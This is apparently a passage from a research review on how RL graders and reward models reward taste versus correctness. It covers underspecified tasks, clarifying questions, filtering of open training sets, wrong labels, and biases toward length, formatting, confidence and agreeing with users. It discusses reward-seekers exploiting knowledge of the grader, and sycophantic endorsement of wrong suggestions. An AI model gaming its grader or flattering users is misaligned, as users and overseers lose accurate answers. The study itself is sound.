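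Pu and colleagues also ran each incomplete version several times to see whether agents could infer what was missing. Of 233 versions of TheAgentCompany tasks, 15 (6%) were benign, meaning that every attempt reached the same successful result. Another 54 (23%) were divergent, meaning that some attempts succeeded and the results varied. Every attempt failed on 146 (63%).

The remaining 18 versions (8%) were clear but had become different tasks. For example, deleting an age range turns "find all users between 18 and 34" into "find all users". The researchers discarded such cases, but if a training set contained one, an agent that did exactly what the prompt asked would fail.

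The benign versions omit inferable preferences, in the terms used for graders. The 6% would probably be higher for ordinary omissions, because the researchers favored details that a language model had rated as critical and hard to guess. Agents also often fail TheAgentCompany tasks with complete instructions, so a missing detail may have been inferable even if every attempt failed.

The divergent versions would have the most influence on RL, because training can strengthen a lucky guess only if some attempts make one.

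### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Scores can also drop when the user eventually provides all the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 clear instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one mathematics problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

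Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than with the original instruction. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 97% to 73% on programming tasks. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm.

The score dropped because the models often proposed a complete solution before they had the facts, then kept parts of it when new facts contradicted them. Repeating every piece of the instruction in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77% on four of the tasks, well short of the 93% it reached with the original instruction. Unlike the deletion experiments, this one therefore provides little evidence about how much knowledge of the grader could help.

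*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training largely closed the gap between how five models performed when they received information gradually and when they received it all at once. The models learned to wait for more information and to match the answers they gave when they had everything at once. They needed no other source of correct answers, which suggests that they already had the ability and were losing points by habitually answering early.

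### Why training rewards a guess

Agents could avoid many of these losses by asking questions, but most rarely ask unless the prompt encourages it. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mixture of complete and vague issues. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the vague issues. Strong encouragement reduced this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model, never asked at any level of encouragement.

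RL on single responses may contribute to this reluctance. The task ends once the grader scores the model's one response, so the model never gets an answer if it asks a question. A question also passes no tests. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two guess a missing requirement correctly, five guess wrong, and one asks what the user wants. The two correct guesses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Under GRPO, the correct guesses get an advantage of +1.73, and the question gets −0.58, the same as a wrong guess. Training therefore discourages asking whenever at least one guess in the group succeeds.

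To reward asking, developers need a simulated user who can answer and a way to score the questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether the questions:

- ask for something the vague issue doesn't already say
- are specific to the issue and different from one another
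- have answers in the complete issue
- concern the categories that best predicted success

A set of questions that does too badly on one measure receives no credit for later measures. The researchers didn't use test results as the reward because that would have required a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions.

On 250 vague issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI, compared with 41.6% when it had the complete issues. CLARITI's questions thus recovered three quarters of the performance lost to vagueness. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Each of CLARITI's questions raised the solve rate by an average of 4.8 percentage points. If a developer deducted more than that from the reward for each question, guessing would earn more reward than asking.

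Other researchers also try to reward only useful questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a benchmark that penalizes both asking too much and failing to ask when necessary.

Agents already ask fewer questions when questions seem to burden the user more. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, and its partial-credit score was 17 points higher than without a user. When they described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and the gain was 26 points.

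Asking the user questions reduces a reward-seeker's advantage only if the user knows what the grader checks. The simulated users in these experiments know much of this because they can read the original instructions. Even so, the complete issue contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions. Someone who reports a bug can supply an error message but can't know that a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`.

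## What open RL training sets contain and how filtering changes them

The measurements so far come mostly from benchmarks, chat logs and preference datasets. How far they apply to RL depends on what developers train on. The leading labs do not publish their training mixes, but some developers of open models do. In those mixes, programs grade the responses to most prompts, so grading depends less on taste than chat logs would suggest. Filtering then changes which of these prompts the model learns from.

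### Prompts by type of grader

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI lists the sources of two mixes of RL prompts, one for a model that reasons at length (Think) and one for a model that answers directly (Instruct). NVIDIA gives counts for each kind of task in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), as does the software company JetBrains in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). The table sorts the prompts by what grades the responses.

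| Grader | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Nemotron 3 Nano | Mellum 2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final answer | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) | 256,000 (73%) | 117,500 (45%) |
| Tests that run the model's code | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) | 22,000 (6%) | 57,500 (22%) |
| Program that checks stated rules, such as a format | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) | 55,000 (16%) | 49,500 (19%) |
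| Program that checks the use of software tools | – | – | 1,700 (under 1%) | 36,000 (14%) |
| Language model as judge | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) | 15,000 (4%) | – |
| Total | 104,869 | 171,950 | about 350,000 | 260,500 |

The first two figures for Mellum 2 are approximate because some of its mathematics problems also involve running code. Other open mixes use no judge. *K2-Think* (2025) describes training on nearly 92,000 prompts in six domains, all with answers that a program can check.

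Prompt counts don't show how often the model trains on each kind of prompt. NVIDIA keeps a fixed ratio of domains in every batch, so a small set of office tasks can have more influence than its size suggests. The table also omits a separate stage in which a reward model graded Nemotron 3 Nano's answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the next model, for which NVIDIA used a reward model throughout the main stage as well, alongside 21 training environments. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint stage that sends each answer to either a checking program or a reward model. The 4% for judges therefore understates how much taste can affect the Nemotron models.

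### How much room each grader leaves

When a program checks the final answer, taste has almost no effect on the grade, but the program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. To avoid such errors, *rStar2-Agent* (2025) uses only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Developers can also add a style preference to an exact grader, so that two correct answers can earn different rewards. JetBrains found that its Instruct model had begun to reason aloud in its answers, so it reduced the reward for correct answers containing words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, the model's mathematics answers averaged 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

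When tests grade the task, how much is left to taste depends on the task's source. Competition problems usually state the required input and output, while GitHub issues, which NVIDIA used in a separate stage for Nemotron 3 Super, often omit details that the tests check. For several of Olmo 3's coding datasets, language models rewrote the problem, wrote a solution and generated the tests. The developers kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. This removes faulty tests, but if a problem has two sensible readings, it also removes any test that conflicts with the solution's reading, so the remaining tests enforce that reading.

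Grading by rule checks depends little on taste because the prompt states the rules, but the checks may not cover much else. One Nemotron 3 Nano task requires a summary in a specified data format, and the reward depends only on the format, so a badly written or inaccurate summary can earn full reward.

Prompts scored by a judge leave the most room for taste. Olmo 3's judge, the language model Qwen3 32B, scores chat answers from 0 to 1. Some of the chat prompts are exam questions with objective answers. The others are requests from WildChat and from an older training set called Tülu 3. These requests make up 14% of the Think mix and 22% of the Instruct mix. If 76% of them are open-ended, as Malaviya and colleagues found for their sample of chat prompts, then about 10% of all Think prompts and 17% of all Instruct prompts leave room for taste in content. The true figures could be lower, because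 the developers rewrote the Tülu 3 requests for clarity and gave the judge reference answers for them.

A reward model can combine preferences learned from people with ones the developer adds. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model partly on HelpSteer3 and on votes from Chatbot Arena. The reward model rates answers from 1 to 5, and NVIDIA then adjusts the ratings for length. If the shortest and longest answers in a group have the same rating, the shortest earns half a point more. NVIDIA makes a similar adjustment for the reasoning that precedes the answer. It reports that these adjustments cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

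### Automatic checks of software tasks

Training sets built from GitHub are too large for people to review task by task. For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collected 21,336 Python tasks and labeled them with a language model trained on the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified. The model predicted whether each issue was clear and whether its tests were fair.

On 413 held-out examples, the model's clarity labels matched the human ratings 79% of the time. But people had rated 329 of those issues clear, so calling every issue clear would have been right 80% of the time. The model correctly flagged some unclear issues, but it wrongly flagged about as many clear ones. Its labels for the tests were more informative, with 67% accuracy compared with 56% for always giving the more common label.

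The successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), used language models to remove unclear tasks instead of only labeling them. A task stayed in the set only if three models all rated its issue clear enough to implement. This cut the set by 20%, from 41,349 tasks to 33,049. Removing tasks with unstable test results left 32,079, covering 20 programming languages.

Many unclear issues probably passed this filter. When the researchers tested their prompt with a single judge on the 1,699 tasks from OpenAI's 2024 review, the judge found only 10% of the issues that people had flagged. Of the issues the judge flagged, 83% had also been flagged by people. The researchers chose this prompt because they prioritized avoiding false alarms. The filter should catch more than the single judge did, since it uses three judges and any one of them can exclude a task.

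Roughly 27% of the tasks left after filtering could still be unclear. This estimate assumes that 38% of the 41,349 tasks were unclear by OpenAI's strict standard, the same share as in SWE-bench, and that 83% of the removed tasks were unclear by that standard.

The researchers also had seven models attempt 300 tasks, which revealed some problems that could not be found from the issue text alone. Tests sometimes expected names that the issue never mentioned, and some issues relied on web pages that the agent might not be able to open. The dataset therefore includes labels for such problems and the function and class names that the tests use, so that developers can add those names to the prompt.

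Adding information can also reveal too much. SWE-rebench V2 includes more than 120,000 additional tasks whose descriptions a language model wrote after seeing the original code change. In a check of 509 descriptions written this way, 23% revealed implementation details that the reference description lacked, and 2.4% explicitly revealed the solution. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), which extends the method to less common programming languages, adds a repair stage before the final selection of tasks.

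### Ill-posed problems and wrong answers in mathematics

Mathematics problems seem less ambiguous, but some lack a necessary condition and others have a wrong reference answer. These faults can spread because developers reuse one another's data. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) counts 1,673,514 entries in 16 open sets of mathematics problems for RL, but only 1,197,691 distinct problems.

Audits find many faults even in widely used collections. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used the language model Qwen3-235B to check 38,272 problems from OpenMathReasoning four times each. The audit removed 4,471 problems (12%). The model judged that 82% of these clearly needed to be removed, mostly because of their format or validity.

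*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a stricter audit of 5,440 problems from another collection, OpenThoughts. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a problem only if it was well posed, its reference answer was valid, and its worked solution had no serious errors. The audit and deduplication left 3,322 problems. The 39% reduction includes duplicates, so it is not an error rate. Neither total separates ill-posed problems, which may have several defensible answers, from clear problems with a wrong answer key.

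A wrong reference answer can make an easy problem look hard. *RREDCoT* (2026) inspected open-rs, a set of 7,000 mathematics problems. Some of the problems looked trivial but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these had wrong reference answers. A developer who selects problems with low success rates could therefore collect these errors by accident.

rStar2-Agent reduced this risk by having Qwen3-32B attempt each problem from one large source 16 times and keeping only problems where the model matched the reference answer at least twice. This removes most problems whose reference answer no sensible solution would reach, but it doesn't remove ambiguity. If a problem has two defensible answers and the model gives the expected one 30% of the time, the problem has a 97% chance of passing.

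### How filtering by success rate changes the mix

Developers also filter clear, correct prompts by how often the model solves them. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards any group of attempts that are all right or all wrong and generates more groups until the batch is full. JetBrains uses an approximate version. NVIDIA tests Nemotron 3 Nano's prompts before training and removes those the model always solves. For the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, the developers sampled eight attempts at each prompt and removed prompts with six or more successes (a success rate above 62.5%).

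If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are unclear because the grader requires something they don't state. The model guesses the requirement 30% of the time. The table shows how many prompts, on average, would produce a mixed group of eight attempts.

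| Prompts | Number | Success rate | Expected number with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 500 | 98% | 75 |
| Clear but harder | 300 | 50% | 298 |
| Unclear | 200 | 30% | 188 |

Unclear prompts make up 20% of the original set but 34% of those left after filtering (188 of 561). The filter removes most of the easy, clear prompts and hardly any of the unclear ones.

If the model instead never guesses the requirement, it fails all eight attempts on each of the 200 unclear prompts, and filtering reduces their share to zero. If it guesses the requirement 30% of the time on half of the unclear prompts and never on the other half, the share of unclear prompts stays at about 20%. Filtering can therefore raise or lower that share, depending on how many of the unstated requirements the model sometimes meets.

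Dynamic sampling doesn't change the balance of what the model learns, because the groups it discards would not have affected training. Even without filtering, unclear prompts would supply 34% of the groups that update the model. Filtering before training can change this balance. Olmo 3's threshold also removes prompts that the model solves six or seven times out of eight, which would still have taught it something. In the example, the threshold would remove nearly all the easy prompts, some of the harder ones and almost none of the unclear ones, raising the unclear share to 44%.

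The share of unclear prompts among those with mixed results can also grow as the model improves. Suppose it learns to solve the harder clear prompts 98% of the time and the easy ones 99.5% of the time, but still guesses the unstated requirements only 30% of the time. Unclear prompts would then make up about 75% of those with mixed results. Bay and Yearick describe a similar pattern in DAPO's training records. The share of discarded prompts rises as the model learns to solve more prompts on every attempt, then levels off because some prompts keep producing mixed results. They don't attribute this to ambiguity, and difficult but clear problems could produce the same pattern.

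A large share of unclear prompts late in training doesn't imply a large advantage for a reward-seeker. If a model learned to predict the unstated requirements, its success rate would rise and filtering would remove those prompts too. The remaining prompts include requirements the model hasn't learned to predict, and perhaps can't.

Filtering may also favor prompts graded by a judge. When eight answers are each marked right or wrong, their rewards are often identical, but a judge that can give any score from 0 to 1 is less likely to give all eight exactly the same score. If half of the non-chat groups in the Olmo 3 Think mix dropped out and all the chat groups remained, the share of prompts graded by a judge would rise from 20% to 34%.

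### Evidence from software tasks and wrong labels

Keeping only the tasks that a model solves at least once in three attempts would remove many of the flawed tasks in SWE-rebench V2. Averaged over five models, at least one of three attempts succeeded on only 6% of the tasks labeled as flawed, compared with 30% of clean tasks similar in programming language and size of the code change. If a fifth of all tasks were flawed, they would make up about 5% of the tasks kept.

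This comparison includes several kinds of flaw, so it doesn't isolate unstated requirements. Three attempts are also fewer than developers usually make in training, and more attempts make rare successes more likely. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues studied this issue with a small model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They counted 218 problems as unsolved because each had produced no reward in at least one training run. In a later test with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. A model may therefore have an occasional lucky success on a prompt that seemed impossible during filtering.

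Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, come closest to testing what happens when a model sometimes meets an arbitrary requirement, though they use wrong reference answers rather than unclear prompts. A wrong answer is "inactive" if the model never produces it, so every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes produces the wrong answer, it is "active" and training reinforces it. Dynamic sampling would discard inactive cases but keep active ones whenever only some attempts match the wrong answer.

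The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and varied the share of wrong reference answers. Even inactive errors reduced the gains from training. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% when 10% of the reference answers had inactive errors, but only to 36.1% when half did. In the second case, the model learned nothing from half of the problems, so it had fewer useful examples.

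When half of the reference answers were wrong, the model's accuracy against the true answers at first improved about equally on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems, apparently because the correct labels taught it general skills that helped on both. Its accuracy on the mislabeled problems later fell behind. The proposed remedy replaces a reference answer with the model's own most common answer if that answer has been stable and is becoming more frequent. With half the labels wrong and inactive, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. On an ambiguous prompt, the same method would replace the grader's reading with the model's usual one, which might not be what the user meant.

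Other studies disagree about how harmful wrong labels are. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, with half the labels wrong, DAPO and four other variants did no better than ordinary GRPO, so discarding groups with identical rewards evidently didn't solve the problem. But *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of the labels wrong. The researchers created those errors by randomly altering the correct answers, for instance by adding a small number or changing the sign. A model may rarely produce such answers, so many of the errors could have been inactive, which would make them less harmful than mistakes the model tends to make.

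## Statistical analysis of what preference labels reward

Researchers can study what a reward model learns from human comparisons by testing which features of an answer predict that people will choose it. This comes closer to measuring the taste share than an agreement rate does, because it shows what annotators reward, not just how often they agree.

### Finding the features behind a choice

Many earlier studies tested features that researchers already suspected mattered, such as length or politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a three-step method for finding features automatically.

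The first step describes how two answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit tends to make each feature represent one recognizable contrast, such as whether an answer contains emojis. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. This step doesn't use the annotators' choices, so the features describe how a dataset's answers differ, whether or not those differences influenced the annotators.

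The second step names the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast. GPT-5 mini then reads the description and marks which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset pass this test.

The third step estimates how each feature affects people's choices, using logistic regression:

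P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive β means people tend to choose the answer with more of the feature. Because the formula includes length, β measures the feature's effect with length held constant. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, in percentage points.

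They applied the method to seven datasets: Community Alignment, PRISM, LMArena votes, upvotes on Reddit comments, the Tülu 3 preference data, and two datasets with many harmful requests, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might drive most of the choices on those prompts and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore describe the prompts where taste can affect choices the most.

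To see how much of people's preferences the features capture, the researchers compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which A won than to a randomly chosen pair in which B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

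| Dataset | AUC of the 32 features | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features recover 67% of the reward model's gain. They also match many of the reasons people give for their choices. Of the explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote, 60% mentioned at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

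### What people reward in each dataset

The two preferences that appeared in every dataset were for direct, relevant answers and for lists and headings over plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
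| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps rather than a change of mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
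| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement rather than guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The same feature can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Movva and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of these five datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it hurt more than any other feature they compared. Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model, which must then learn a compromise or infer from the prompt which standard applies.

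The name of a feature doesn't always explain why people reward or penalize it. Community Alignment annotators penalized responses that brought up sustainability, apparently because it was irrelevant. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt. The annotators were not hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. But a reward model trained on their choices could also penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

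Labels like these affect reward models. A reward model trained on LMArena votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in its other scores.

Most preferences the method detects hold across the prompts in a dataset. Predicting choices from embeddings of the answers alone gave an average AUC of 0.717. Including the prompt raised this to 0.722, and letting the effect of an answer's features depend on the prompt raised it to 0.726. An answer often reveals what the prompt asked for, so the prompt may matter more than these small gains suggest. A preference gives a reward-seeker little lasting advantage to the extent that it is the same for every prompt.

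Knowing the grader could help more when annotators' preferences differ. In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of lists. It lowered the win rate by 48 points overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations to adjust the prediction for this feature raised the AUC on that person's other conversations by at most 1.1%. Adjusting for more features might help more, but the dataset has too few conversations per person to test that reliably.

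### Style control on LMArena

LMArena's operators use a simpler regression to separate style from substance. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a strength based on its wins and losses. A model could gain strength by writing longer answers with more formatting, even if their content was no better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four differences between the answers to the formula:

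log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold text

Each difference is relative to the total for both answers, so 20 extra words count for more between two short answers than between two long ones. LMSYS then normalized the differences to make their coefficients comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer wins 56% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's answer.

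Length mattered far more than formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length.

Style control changed some models' rankings substantially. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and tied for first on a set of harder prompts.

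*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang et al., 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the regression controlled for model strength and the other style features, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, so much of the apparent advantage of a cheerful tone came from other differences between the answers. The tone users prefer also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, perhaps because some users asked the model to make fun of them. A helpful model could infer from such a prompt that the user wants a negative tone.

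Other leaderboards make similar corrections. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a regression to estimate which answer an automatic judge would prefer if both were equally long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for loading time, which can influence a vote but isn't part of the answer.

Style control shows that votes are associated with length, but not that users like length for its own sake. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. If length partly reflects quality, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. The adjustment can also fail to account for taste, because its four features don't cover word choice, structure or which reading of the prompt the answer follows.

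*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used LMArena votes to estimate how much more valuable chatbots became to their users between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, 61% of the gain came from more intelligent models, as measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and how much text they could process. The rest came from attributes such as tone, readability and formatting. These attributes accounted for 29% of the gain for coding, but 44% to 47% for practical advice.

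That split can't be used as a taste share because it describes progress between two generations of models, not differences among one model's answers to the same prompt.

### Length and agreement with the user

Singhal and colleagues drew attention to the link between length and reward in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that preference models often favored answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. Later work suggests that developers have changed the preference for length more than the preference for agreement.

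Annotators' ratings show less influence from length in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind. The correlation between an answer's verbosity and its helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer, while Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 in HelpSteer2.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including several near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length and a longer version of the correct answer. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The oldest reward model preferred the longer version, but several newer ones penalized it and sometimes scored the shorter wrong answer higher. Fein and colleagues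 attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Long answers could therefore earn more reward from some reward models and less from others.

Agreement with the user was more persistent. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models endorsed it in 24% to 63% of cases. The lowest rate came from one of the newer models, but another new model's rate was 58%, nearly as high as the oldest model's.

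All five reward models also scored confident answers higher than hesitant ones. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy in ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. They scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones, too. Hedging matters beyond style because a user is better off knowing that an answer may be wrong.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these preferences from inside the reward models. For length, they compared a model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it. This reduced the effect of length with little loss of accuracy, and a similar method worked for uncertainty. It failed for agreement, because reducing support for users who were wrong also reduced support for users who were right. A developer can't simply subtract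 a preference that a reward model represents together with signs of correctness.

### Tests that set style against correctness

In ordinary preference data, the better answer is often also longer or better formatted. To separate quality from length and formatting, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses three versions each of one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. For safety prompts, "correct" means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

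Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three, both answers have the same style. In another three, the correct answer is more elaborate, so a reward model that favors elaborate answers can easily choose it. In the last three, the incorrect answer is more elaborate, so the model must give correctness more weight than style to choose correctly.

In one example, a reward model scored one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct answer scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

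Even leading reward models of 2024 chose the correct answer in 46.6% of the comparisons where the incorrect one was more elaborate, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models have since changed, as the reversed preference for length shows, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of removing biases from reward models, still uses the test's comparisons with matched styles and those in which style favors the incorrect answer.

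*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that human evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring factual accuracy separately from other qualities made language-model judges more accurate but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

Newer benchmarks are designed to keep style from revealing the preferred answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognize which answer meets a particular user's requirements. It reports that none of the simple classifiers trained to pick the preferred answer from style alone exceeded 65% accuracy. This limits how accurate a reward model can be by judging style, but it doesn't show how much style affects its scores.

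### Why predictive accuracy is not a share of variance

The 67% reported by Movva and colleagues is a share of the reward model's gain in AUC over chance, not the share of preferences determined by taste. The features' average AUC of 0.672 means that they explain about 9% of the variance in people's choices, assuming that A and B win equally often and that scores are normally distributed. Under the same assumptions, the reward model's average AUC of 0.766 corresponds to about 21%. The features therefore explain about 43% as much variance as the reward model does.

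If the reward model's predicted probabilities are accurate and reflect everything the features capture, the features also explain 43% of the variance in its predictions. The same calculation gives about 86% for LMArena and 10% for HH-RLHF.

These figures still don't separate taste from correctness. The features include whether an answer is relevant and whether it avoids the question, but a prompt plainly implies that a good answer should address what was asked. The unexplained part could contain subtle errors, or tastes that 32 features can't describe. Removing prompts with objectively correct answers also makes the two answers in a pair more likely to be equally correct, which would raise the share attributed to taste compared with a full training set.

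Length has a small effect on the same scale. If LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 is for a difference in length of one standard deviation, length explains about 1.5% of the variance in votes. Some of that variance comes from disagreement between users, which no model can predict. On LMArena, the reward model in Movva and colleagues' study explained about 14% of the variance in choices, so length might account for roughly a tenth of the variance in such a model's predictions.

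Length may explain a smaller share of the variance in reward for newer reward models. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. Its average size across the five reward models was 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so length would account for only about 1%. The share could be larger if a reward model scores long answers higher on some prompts and short answers higher on others, because opposite effects cancel in an average.

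*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, but almost none of the variance in human ratings of the same answers. Differences between prompts don't affect training under GRPO, so a correlation calculated across all prompts can make a feature look more or less important than it is in training.

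The variation among the answers matters as much as the grader's preferences, and *RM-Bench* shows how much. Suppose that being correct adds c to an answer's reward, and that each step toward a more elaborate style adds s. In the comparisons where style favors the incorrect answer, the styles differ by an average of 4/3 steps. An accuracy near 50% means that this style advantage roughly cancels the value of being correct, so s is about 0.75c. Among the six answers to a prompt, the variances are then

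correctness: c² / 4 = 0.25c²

style: 2s² / 3 = 0.375c²

Style would account for 60% of their combined variance. But these answers differ far more in style than one model's attempts usually do. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the formatted ones 423. With the same grader, style's share would fall to 14% if style varied only a third as much, because its variance would be a ninth as large. If, in addition, 90% of the answers were correct instead of half, the share would rise to 32%.

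A variance share also doesn't show the direction of an effect, because squaring removes the sign. A reward model that consistently preferred wrong answers, as can happen when they endorse a user's mistake, would have a large correctness term and a small taste share. A low taste share therefore means that correctness and reward are strongly related, but not necessarily that correct answers get higher rewards.

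### The closest published figures

The human ratings in HelpSteer2 come close to the division that the variance formula requires. Annotators scored each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.943 between the two. Differences in rated correctness therefore account for 89% of the variance in helpfulness, leaving at most 11% for taste and noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attribute only about 2% of the variance in helpfulness to differences between prompts, so nearly all of it is between answers to the same prompt.

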